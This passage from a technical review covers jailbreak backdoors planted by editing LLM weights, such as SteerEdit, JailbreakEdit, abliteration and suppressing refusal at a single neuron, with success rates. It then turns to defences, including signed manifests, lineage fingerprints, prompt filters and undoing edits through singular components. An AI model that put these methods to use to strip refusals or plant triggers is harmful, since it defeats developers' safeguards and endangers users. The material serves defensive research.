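The comparison between SteerEdit and removal of the refusal direction used Llama-3-8B and StrongREJECT's requests and rubric. As before, "utility" is the average share of the model's original AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores that it kept.

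| Llama-3-8B | Success with trigger | Success without trigger | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0% | 1.4% | 100% |
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 98.6% |
| SteerEdit without the constraint that limits it to the trigger | 65.5% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.8% | 82.0% | 56.0% |

Removing the direction is the stronger attack for someone who edits a private copy and only wants answers, while SteerEdit is more useful to someone who passes the model on. The third row shows that the selectivity doesn't come from the steering vector. Selectivity lowered the success rate by 12 points but preserved most of the model's utility.

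The 56.0% for removing the refusal direction probably overstates the damage from abliteration. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 8B kept 93% of its TruthfulQA score and 98% of its GSM8K score. Those two figures would put the three-part average at 64% even if the AlpacaEval score had fallen to zero. Either Yin and colleagues' version of the edit did more harm, or a difference in scoring explains the gap.

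With the trigger, SteerEdit also reached success rates of 60.0% on Llama-2-7B and 45.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. It was less selective on some request sets. On the Do-Not-Answer questions, the edited Llama-3-8B succeeded on 25.4% without the trigger, compared with 17.8% for the unedited model.

Yin and colleagues designed SteerEdit to reduce safety fallback. On Llama-3-8B, the gap between apparent agreement and success was 2.8 points for SteerEdit and 29.2 for JailbreakEdit. Part of this difference may arise because apparent agreement is measured by counting stock phrases, which JailbreakEdit promotes and SteerEdit does not.

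Ke and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they built their own version of SteerEdit and scored its answers to the JailbreakBench requests with several judges. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the trigger, they found:

| Measure | JailbreakEdit | SteerEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction (Do-Not-Answer classifier) | 94% | 60% |
| Unsafe (Llama Guard 3) | 50% | 73% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score, out of 100 | 5.0 | 63.8 |
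| Completes the requested task | 2% | 50% |

SteerEdit looked less compliant but gave far more help. We would expect this if JailbreakEdit's vector mainly promotes agreeing words and SteerEdit's weakens refusal. But JailbreakEdit had damaged this model, and SteerEdit changed several layers instead of one, so the source of the vector may not be the main cause. On Llama-3-8B, which JailbreakEdit had not damaged, SteerEdit still had the higher StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench (39.4 against 11.2), but JailbreakEdit scored slightly higher on the Do-Not-Answer and Addition sets.

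### The retest on Qwen3

Ke and colleagues found that SteerEdit was selective in both Llama models on StrongREJECT's requests. Llama-3-8B's mean score was 46.7 with the trigger and 2.4 without it. The edit was less selective on JailbreakBench, where, even without the trigger, Llama Guard marked 23% of the edited Llama-3-8B's answers as unsafe, compared with 2% for the unedited model. A recipient who ran that test could notice that something was wrong.

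The approach failed on Qwen3 models, although the steering vector worked. When Ke and colleagues added it to Qwen3-8B's activations at run time, the mean StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 36.2. In Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 3.0 to 31.9 at the best strength they tried, then fell to 17.1 when they increased the strength further.

Writing the same vector into Qwen3-8B's weights had practically no effect at any of the five strengths tried. Scores stayed between 1.5 and 2.6 with the trigger and between 1.8 and 2.6 without it. A looser version of the edit had more effect on Qwen3-4B, but the model scored 26 with the trigger and 29 without it. No version tried on Qwen3 both weakened refusal substantially and limited the effect to the trigger.

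A successful run-time test therefore doesn't show that a triggered edit will work. At run time, a researcher decides when to add the vector. In an edited model, this depends on wᵀx, so the matrix's input must differ enough between prompts with and without the trigger. Abliteration doesn't have this problem because it is meant to affect every prompt. Ke and colleagues hypothesise that the distribution of Qwen3's activations on ordinary text makes a selective edit harder.

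A researcher can also steer at every token, while an edit tied to a trigger acts directly only where the trigger appears, and attention has to carry the effect to the rest of the prompt. Ke and colleagues tested how much the choice of tokens matters in Llama-3.1-8B by controlling a single refusal-related entry of its activations on 32 requests. Llama Guard marked 96.9% of the answers as unsafe when they controlled the entry throughout the prompt, but only 31.2% when they controlled it at four tokens next to the reply.

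The failure on Qwen3 may also be specific to Ke and colleagues' version of SteerEdit. They worked from the published description, could not confirm that their Qwen3 version matched the original method, and excluded these results from their main comparison. Yin and colleagues had not tested Qwen3. Other edits did become selective on Qwen3. In Ke and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on JailbreakBench, for example, DualEdit had a mean StrongREJECT score of 56.5 with its trigger and 5.6 without it. The SteerEdit results on Qwen3 are therefore evidence that this steering vector is hard to convert into an edit, but they don't show that Qwen3 models resist triggered edits in general.

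## Switching refusal off at one neuron

JailbreakEdit changes one matrix, and abliteration changes dozens. In 2026, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple stopped most refusals in each of seven chat models by controlling just one neuron. They did this while the model ran, without changing its weights, so they showed a weak point in how models refuse but did not produce a weight edit.

### A neuron compared with a direction

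A neuron here is one entry, hᵢ, of the middle vector of an MLP, just before the last matrix. As in Geva and colleagues' look-up table, it can only add more or less of one fixed vector, dᵢ. For this reason Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Holding the neuron at a constant value m changes the layer's output by

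(m − hᵢ)dᵢ

The refusal direction, by contrast, is spread over many entries of the residual stream. If the direction is (½, ½, ½, ½) and the activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), the activation's component along the direction is 2, and setting one entry of the activation to zero only lowers it to 1.5.

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether controlling a single entry of the residual stream would also switch off refusal. The best entry gave a success rate of 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B, far below the 98% and 91% they reached with an MLP neuron. They attribute the gap to the MLP's non-linear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives each one its own role. Entries of the residual stream are more arbitrary, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give the same model.

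Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, erased the refusal direction using only its largest entries. About half of the entries were enough for over 90% of the full effect in four models. After a random rotation of the direction, the same procedure had almost no effect. The direction is therefore more concentrated in some entries than others, but it still occupies far too many for one of them to replace the rest.

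### Results on 100 held-out requests

Five of the seven models were from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. Kazemi and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They tuned the intervention on 191 HarmBench requests, then tested it unchanged on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

They tried two versions. The first holds the neuron at one fixed value for every token of the prompt and the reply. The second adapts to the prompt, as explained below. For comparison, they also erased the refusal direction at every layer. An answer counted as a success if a Claude model judged it coherent and not a refusal.

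| Model | Success: fixed value | Success: adaptive | Success: direction erased | MMLU change: fixed value | MMLU change: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77% | 72% | 81% | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 98% | 95% | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 88% | 94% | −8.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 95% | 96% | −10.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 91% | 95% | −7.9 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 96% | −8.3 | −1.6 |
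| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 91% | 95% | −18.2 | −1.2 |
| Average | 91.7% | 90.4% | 93.1% | −8.8 | −0.6 |

Holding one neuron at a fixed value works about as well as erasing the whole direction, at least on these measures. The gap between 91.7% and 93.1% is only 10 answers out of 700, and it disappears with the other judge, Llama Guard 3, which flagged 91.9% of answers as unsafe with the neuron fixed and 91.6% with the direction erased.

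Neither judge measures how useful the answers are. Under its instructions, Claude counts any attempt to comply as a non-refusal, even a poor one. Claude also judges whether the answer contains information that would help with the request, but this doesn't affect the success rate. Llama Guard 3 can flag an answer partly because of the request. It flagged 83 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, although Claude accepted only 77 as coherent and non-refusing. A StrongREJECT score would have been useful, given how far it diverged from Llama Guard on JailbreakEdit's answers.

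The attack didn't become weaker as models grew, and the smallest model in Kazemi and colleagues' study resisted it best. This is somewhat surprising, because larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found this pattern in tests of 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest.

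### Why the fixed value is costly

Setting a neuron to a fixed value changes its activation almost as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Suppose the activation averages 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the fixed value is −25. The intervention then lowers the activation by an average of 30 on harmful prompts and 25 on harmless ones, which the model would not have refused anyway.

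The adaptive version first runs the prompt without intervening and measures how active the neuron is. If the neuron is strongly active, the push is as large as before. If it is nearly inactive, the push is about as large as the usual gap in its activity between harmful and harmless prompts, which is 5 in this example. This reduced the average drop in MMLU score from 8.8 points to 0.6, close to the 0.3-point drop from erasing the refusal direction.

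In every model, the neuron was fixed at a value with the opposite sign from its average activation on harmful prompts and roughly 3 to 35 times the magnitude. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest ratio and its MMLU score fell the least, while Llama-3.1-70B had the largest ratio and its score fell the most. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the neuron in Qwen3-1.7B is easier to separate from general ability, but a smaller change relative to the neuron's normal range would explain the result equally well.

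With the fixed value, scores on GSM8K fell by only 1.2 points on average. Kazemi and colleagues say this is because mathematics depends less on the parts of the model involved in safety. But they scored MMLU by the answer letter alone, which may exaggerate the loss on that test, as in Ke and colleagues' tests. The letter comes immediately after the prompt, where these neurons are most active on harmful requests.

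### The neuron before safety training

Kazemi and colleagues also looked at the same neuron in the base versions of four Qwen3 models, where it already largely separated JailbreakBench's harmful requests from everyday harmless ones. The neuron was active on the harmful words themselves in three of the base models, and at the start of the model's continuation in the fourth. In the chat models, it was active on the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, just before the model replies.

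They conclude that safety training changes when the neuron is active and connects it to refusal, but does not create the neuron. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found for the refusal direction in base models. It also makes developers less likely to avoid the weakness just by changing the safety data, because pretraining already provides a convenient signal for refusal to depend on.

However, these neurons do not detect harm in general. When Kazemi and colleagues searched 20,000 pieces of ordinary text for the passages that activated each neuron most, they mostly found sexually explicit or age-restricted material. In Llama-3.1-70B, they found descriptions of people organising crimes. Such a neuron could separate the two sets of requests by responding to restricted subjects, without representing whether a request would cause harm. The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B does respond to more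 than single words, since it was active on a question about murdering someone but not on one about where to find a murder of crows.

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) tested what safety training adds by comparing base and chat versions of eight Llama and Qwen2.5 models. They found neurons in both versions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Strengthening these neurons generally made the chat models refuse more firmly, whereas in the base models it changed the content of the reply but never produced a refusal.

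Switching off 0.1% of the MLP neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of the eight chat models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate on JailbreakBench fell from 87% to 2%. But when Herring and colleagues scored the answers with a StrongREJECT rubric, the average improvement was 31% in the Qwen models and only 6% in the Llama models. For the Llama models, the drop in refusals therefore greatly overstates the gain in helpfulness.

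### Reading the neuron as a detector

If the neuron is active on harmful requests, someone who hosts a model could use its activation to decide which requests to block. The model already computes this activation, so the check adds almost no computation. Kazemi and colleagues tested the idea on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which look harmful. They compared the neurons with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters.

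| Detector | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.950 | 0.848 | 90.2% | 0.969 |
| Neurons in the other six models | 0.655–0.880 | 0.728–0.936 | 79.1–84.2% | 0.853–0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.834 | 0.949 | 90.2% | 0.975 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The Llama-3.1-8B neuron flagged 190 of the 200 harmful prompts and about 34 safe ones. Llama Guard flagged about 167 harmful prompts and about 9 safe ones. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Unlike recall and precision, it doesn't depend on the threshold.

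The recall of 0.950 is for the best of seven neurons, and Kazemi and colleagues computed it at that neuron's optimal threshold. A host would have to choose the threshold in advance, so its results could be worse. The other six neurons are clearly less accurate than Llama Guard. This matches Shone and Dunlap's more general finding that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

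False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rarer than in XSTest. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the Llama-3.1-8B neuron would catch 95 harmful prompts and flag about 1,350 safe ones. Llama Guard would catch 83 and flag about 360 safe ones. Real false-alarm rates should be lower, since most safe prompts don't resemble those in XSTest, but the neuron would still be better suited to selecting prompts for a second check than to blocking them outright.

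XSTest also contains no prompts designed to keep the neuron inactive. Arditi and colleagues found a string that suppressed the refusal direction in one model, and a similar string might hide a harmful request from a detector that reads one neuron. *Tripwire* (2026) describes a defence that uses the signal from several such neurons to trigger the model's own refusal. It also cautions that a neuron may only correlate with the safety judgement, in which case intervening on it could make the model less useful without making it safer.

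### Enough to stop refusal, but not its only location

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that safety "is not robustly distributed across model weights" but depends on individual neurons. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because they show that a strong push on one neuron is enough to stop refusal. This can be true even if refusal is spread evenly over many neurons.

Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is above 5. Switching off any one of them leaves a score of 9, so the model still refuses. Holding one of them at −5 lowers the score to 4, and the model answers. Each neuron is therefore sufficient by Kazemi and colleagues' test, although it contributes only a tenth of the signal. Kazemi and colleagues held neurons at values far outside their normal range, so their results don't rule out this arrangement.

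This also makes it misleading to treat the study as the latest step in steady progress towards editing fewer neurons. NeuroStrike, a 2025 attack that Kazemi and colleagues call the most comparable to their own, removed up to 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers and succeeded on 76.9% of requests on average. Removing neurons takes away their contribution, while pushing one to an extreme value adds a large vector that the model would not normally produce. Kazemi and colleagues showed how much such a push can add by strengthening a different neuron, one associated with suicide, in three Qwen3 models. Nearly all of 20 innocent prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean, then produced text about suicide.

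There is also direct evidence of redundancy. Qwen3-14B has two more neurons that are each sufficient to switch refusal off, so refusal can't be located in any one of the three alone. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a 2026 audit of methods for choosing neurons, found that two methods could each make a model refuse even though they chose largely different neurons.

Siu and colleagues found the same kind of spread at a larger scale. They erased the refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks and looked for the smallest set of blocks that reproduced the full effect. These sets contained 28% to 48% of the blocks before the layer where they measured the direction. In Qwen3-4B, the set contained 28%, and erasing the direction from only the remaining blocks still gave a success rate of 34.6%. Kazemi and colleagues reached 98% in the same model with a single neuron. Many parts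 of the model help produce the refusal signal, but a large enough change at one neuron overrides them.

Facts seem to be similarly spread across neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

The right defence depends on whether one neuron carries the refusal signal or only has enough influence to override it. If refusal depended on one neuron, spreading it over more neurons would be an obvious remedy. If it is already spread out, a defence must also limit how far a single neuron can shift the result, or make later layers correct the shift.

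The study also leaves open how well a permanent edit would work. A change to the weights could in principle have the same effect as holding the neuron at a fixed value, but it would probably cause the same loss of ability. The adaptive version avoids most of that loss by running each prompt twice, which a fixed change to one matrix can't do. Someone running a private copy doesn't need to edit the weights anyway, because the program that runs the model can control the neuron. The weights file is then unchanged, so its checksum still matches.

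## Signed files and run-time filters

Steering a model while it runs leaves its weights file unchanged, but JailbreakEdit, abliteration and SteerEdit all change the file. Anyone who has the original weights or their checksum can therefore detect these edits in a downloaded copy without knowing how they work. Any difference from the original is reason enough to reject the file.

### Why one changed weight is enough

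A checksum is a short number computed from all the bytes of a file. Publishers compute it with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in an unpredictable pattern. The function's designers intended to make it impossible, in practice, to construct a second file with the same hash. A plain sum would be less secure because an attacker could hide one change with another. For example, the weights 12, 7 and 5 add up to 24, but so do 13, 6 and 5.

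This makes the check equally sensitive to small and large edits. JailbreakEdit barely changed Llama 2's MMLU score, but it rewrote most of the numbers in one matrix, and even the smallest change to any one of them would have produced a different hash.

### From a checksum to a signed manifest

A checksum helps only if it comes from a trustworthy source. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the checksum next to it. A checksum shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that it can't show whether they were ever the right bytes. A digital signature ties the checksum to a publisher. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

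A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, configuration files and the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format that covers them all with one signature. Combined with the advice in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, the procedure is:

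1. The publisher computes the hash of every file.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest with a standard layout.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature with the model.
4. The user checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. The user recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.
6. The user loads the model only if every hash matches.

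The publisher's identity matters in step 4 because an attacker can upload an edited model under a name similar to the original's and attach a valid signature of their own. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore specifies the identity or certificate fingerprints that a user should see when verifying a Granite model.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes on an ordinary processor. Hashing the files as they arrive avoids much of this delay. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that this added less than 0.1% to delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%.

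### A test on a production model

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier of this kind against their own attack on a production Qwen model. The attack alters six tensors (named blocks of weights) in a component that looks up stored values. The verifier authenticates the manifest, recomputes the hash of every weights file, and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or modified. It accepted the unmodified model, but rejected the altered one and flagged exactly the six altered tensors.

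A hash of the whole file shows only that something in it has changed, so identifying the changed tensors requires a finer comparison, such as a separate hash for each tensor. The rejection is expected from how hashes work, but the test adds evidence that the whole procedure works on a full production model and doesn't require finding the trigger.

It also shows why the manifest has to be complete. The component that Fogel and colleagues attacked includes a table of stored values, but some versions of their attack don't change it. A user who verified only the table would have missed those versions.

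### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can't reveal an edit made before the publisher signed. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and publication. If the publisher signs at both points, comparing the two manifests exposes any change in between.

Attackers may also gain control of the signing system. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) explains that many software registries sign whatever they receive, so a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a signing system that many model publishers use. The flaw let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

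Verification also covers the files only as they were when checked. In the serving systems Kliukovkin studied, the verified model then sits in storage that other programs running alongside the server could modify. If only the model server restarts, it reloads the files without another check.

Some attacks change parts of a model other than its weights. Certain file formats also store a computation graph, which lists the operations the model performs. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) put their backdoor into this graph, where a checksum of the weights alone can't detect it. They recommend hashing or signing the entire graph, keeping a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and regularly comparing deployed graphs with stored versions.

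A manifest that covers the file containing the graph closes this gap in what people sign. The same applies to prompt templates and configuration files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through such files that signing the whole release would prevent, provided the user verifies every file when running the model. But open model hubs rarely work this way, because people expect to be able to change templates and configuration files freely.

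### Honest copies that fail the check

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the developer signed. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four, so that the model needs less memory. This changes the stored weights, so a faithful copy fails the checksum just as an edited one does. Whoever made the copy, usually a third party, can sign it. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature shows who made the file, not whether it is faithful to the original. Someone could edit the weights before quantising them and signing the result.

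A user could instead repeat the quantisation from the original weights and compare hashes. This works only if the user's computer rounds every number exactly as the computer that made the quantised file did. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding after each step gives 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. Programs built with different compiler settings differ in this way, which can change the stored weights.

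In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Of the 198 that contained model weights, none recorded all the inputs needed to repeat the quantisation. GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its rounding settings, and none of the repositories described it. The original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for 148.

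In four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any files of one popular 4-bit type from the published information alone. But when they added the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact precision used for each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one type of processor. One compiler setting also gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Better records and a standard setting would therefore solve much of the problem.

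Accepting copies that are merely close to the expected result would be risky. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as legitimate variation, and that a targeted edit evaded their statistical test altogether.

Fine-tuned copies are harder to verify, because repeating the training requires the data, the exact settings and much more computing power. CoSAI suggests that whoever modifies a model add a new signature, which creates a record of successive versions. The recipient still has to trust each signer.

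Someone who has the original weights, not just their checksum, can also subtract them from the weights of a suspect copy. After JailbreakEdit alone, the two models differ by a rank-one change to a single matrix, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually changes many matrices in less regular ways. But if an attacker fine-tunes the model after editing it, the edit is only one part of a large difference. The backdoor may still work, since BadEdit's backdoors survived fine-tuning.

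### What a lineage fingerprint adds

A lineage fingerprint tests whether two models share an ancestor, even if one has since changed. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compute theirs from the weights alone. For each block of the model, they multiply the matrix that writes to the residual stream by the one that reads from it:

M = W_out W_in

In independently trained models, M has a similar component along the identity matrix I, so this component says nothing about ancestry. Thakur and Khoury remove it:

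R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here d is the number of rows of M, and tr(M) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The score for two models is the cosine similarity of their remainders R, averaged over all blocks. Related models score close to 1 and independent ones close to 0.

In tests on GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters, the score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from independently trained models. It also separated descendants from models that only imitated another model's outputs. Among public models with Llama 2's architecture, it correctly identified three descendants and seven unrelated models. However, the score is symmetric, so it can't show which of two related models came first.

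A high score doesn't show that a copy is unedited either. The fingerprint still matches after someone merges a low-rank change into the weights, and JailbreakEdit's change has the lowest possible rank. Even if an edit reduced one block's similarity from 1 to 0, far more than a small edit should, the average across a model with 32 blocks would still be 31/32, or about 0.97. The fingerprint can expose a false claim about which model a file came from, but it is a poor test for tampering.

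### Checking a model that someone else runs

A customer of a remote service has no file to hash. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider return a commitment with each answer, which is a short tag that fixes the model's activations so that the provider can't alter them afterwards. The customer then selects some layers, and the provider supplies proofs about them that the customer can check without a GPU. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of that time.

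According to Baser and colleagues, earlier methods require much more computation. Zero-knowledge proofs can certify the whole computation without revealing the weights, but they take minutes per query for large models. TOPLOC is more practical, but the customer needs the weights and a GPU to repeat the computation.

Checking only some layers takes less computation but gives the customer a weaker guarantee. If an edit affects one layer of 32 and only a check of that layer can expose it, checking four random layers would catch the edit in one query out of eight, and in at least one of 20 independent queries with probability 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93%. Baser and colleagues instead choose the layers that matter most to the output, which helps only if the edit affects one of them.

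Another way to check a remote model is to run it on special hardware that signs a statement of which program and weights it ran. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE that would tie weights to approved chips. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

Both approaches depend on a trusted reference model. If the provider names an edited model as the one it offers, a proof that it ran those weights will be correct but won't help the customer.

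### How widely publishers sign models

Some large publishers now routinely sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature shows that the file is the one NVIDIA published. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models, including the recent version 5.0, but still calls signing an experimental feature.

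Model hubs are less consistent. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the OMS format, says it has integrated the format into NGC and Google's Kaggle, and describes a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) introduced a way for automated systems to upload models without a stored access token, which an attacker could steal. This controls who can upload a model but doesn't give the recipient a signature on the weights.

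Signing was initially rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). These signatures covered individual changes to a repository, not a manifest of the finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that outsiders also had trouble verifying the signatures because the site did not publish its users' public keys.

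A signature has no effect unless someone verifies it, and progress on verification has been slower. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that enforcement when a server downloads a model "remains manual". KServe, a widely used system for running models, commonly downloads the files from online storage at startup without verifying them. Kliukovkin proposed an automatic check, which KServe's developers were still reviewing.

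### Filtering prompts to an edited model

A host who unknowingly runs an edited model can still try to stop the trigger from working. Yin and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3-8B. ONION removes words that look out of place, as a rare trigger string usually does. BEAT attaches the user's prompt to a known harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse that request. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly.

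The table gives success rates on StrongREJECT requests with the trigger and refusal rates on safe XSTest prompts. For the unedited model, these were 1.0% and 4.0%, respectively.

| Defence | JailbreakEdit: success | JailbreakEdit: safe prompts refused | DualEdit: success | DualEdit: safe prompts refused | SteerEdit: success | SteerEdit: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 22.8% | 37.2% | 4.4% | 53.5% | 1.2% |
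| ONION | 5.9% | 24.4% | 11.8% | 6.4% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| BEAT | 4.9% | 25.6% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.9% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 4.8% |

Each defence stopped between 68% and 82% of the successful jailbreaks, whichever edit the model had. The stronger edits therefore still had higher success rates, and none of the defences brought an edited model back to a 1.0% success rate. The ranking of the defences is less certain, because the gap between BEAT and Self-Reminder on JailbreakEdit is only six answers across 288 requests, which could be chance.

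Self-Reminder caused the most over-refusal, raising refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 40.0% on the model edited with JailbreakEdit. Yin and colleagues describe substantial over-refusal with this defence across all attacks, but for SteerEdit the rate was 4.8%, close to the unedited model's 4.0%. They did not report results for any of the defences on the unedited model, so we can't tell how much of the over-refusal comes from the reminder itself and how much from its interaction with a damaged model.

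ONION and BEAT both depend on a trigger. ONION's result may not carry over to triggers that fit naturally into a sentence, and neither defence can detect an abliterated model, because it answers harmful requests without a trigger. A reminder could still affect such a model, but perhaps not reliably. Llama 2's safety prompt restored many refusals in Arditi and colleagues' abliterated Llama 2 models, but few in their Qwen models.

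## Finding and undoing an edit without the original weights

A checksum exposes an edit only if the recipient knows the original file's checksum. Someone who has only the suspect model can still look for traces of an edit in its weights or search for a hidden trigger. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but the main studies of single-matrix edits looked at inserted false facts, not jailbreaks, and most trigger scanners have been tested only on backdoors introduced during training.

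### Why a strong edit stands out

We can write any matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

The vectors a₁, a₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of b₁, b₂, …. The numbers σ₁, σ₂, …, in descending order, are the singular values, and each term of the sum is a singular component. The first component describes the matrix's strongest response to any input of length 1. An edit like ROME's adds another rank-one piece, uwᵀ, whose size is the length of u times the length of w. If this size is much larger than σ₁, the edit becomes the new first component.

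Let diag(3,2,1) be the matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 3, 2 and 1, and each singular component acts on one coordinate.

- An edit of size 10 to the last coordinate gives diag(3,2,11). Dropping the largest component leaves diag(3,2,0), so the edit is gone, together with the original 1.
- An edit of size 1 gives diag(3,2,2). Dropping the largest component leaves diag(0,2,2), which has lost an innocent part and still contains the edit.

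Here the edit lines up with an existing component. Usually it doesn't, and a weak edit then mixes with several components. For example, suppose we add to diag(3,1) an edit whose u and w both point along (0.6, 0.8). An edit of size 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the new first component. At size 1, the similarity is 0.78 with the first component and 0.62 with the second, so dropping either one removes only part of the edit.

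### Naming and removing an inserted fact

Youssef and colleagues tested this idea in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They inserted one false fact at a time with ROME or a close variant, r-ROME. The defender knows neither the original weight matrix nor the inserted fact.

To identify the inserted fact, the researchers turned the rest of the model into a decoder. They placed 600 edited matrices in the model one at a time, gave it the same meaningless input each time, and trained the other weights until the model produced the inserted answer. For a model edited to say that the Greek army has its headquarters in Glasgow, the right output was "Glasgow". On matrices from new edits, the decoder named the inserted answer in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the editing method.

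To undo an edit, they dropped up to 15 of the largest components and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's. These are the results for ROME:

| Model | Inserted answer named | Similarity of edit to first component | Original output restored, one component dropped | Original output restored, best result | Edit still works, 15 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 0.98 | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
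| GPT-J | 97.6% | 0.77 | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 0.20 | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | below 0.77 | 31.9% | 62.9% | 24.5% |

The similarities explain why dropping a single component is nearly enough on GPT2-XL but achieves almost nothing on Llama-3. In Llama-3, the edit has similarities of 0.20 to 0.37 with each of the first four components, and dropping all four restores 61% of the original outputs. Similarity doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 has the worst result, though. Dropping one component helps about as much on Qwen2.5 as on GPT-J, but a quarter of the edits remain after 15 components are dropped.

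Removing an edit is also easier than restoring what was there before. With 15 components dropped, Llama-3 gave neither the inserted answer nor the original one for about 14% of the edits. Similarly, in the toy case, the original 1 disappears along with the edit. The loss seems limited, at least when the defender changes only the edited matrix. Llama-3 scored about as well on six language tests, including MMLU, after the repair as before it.

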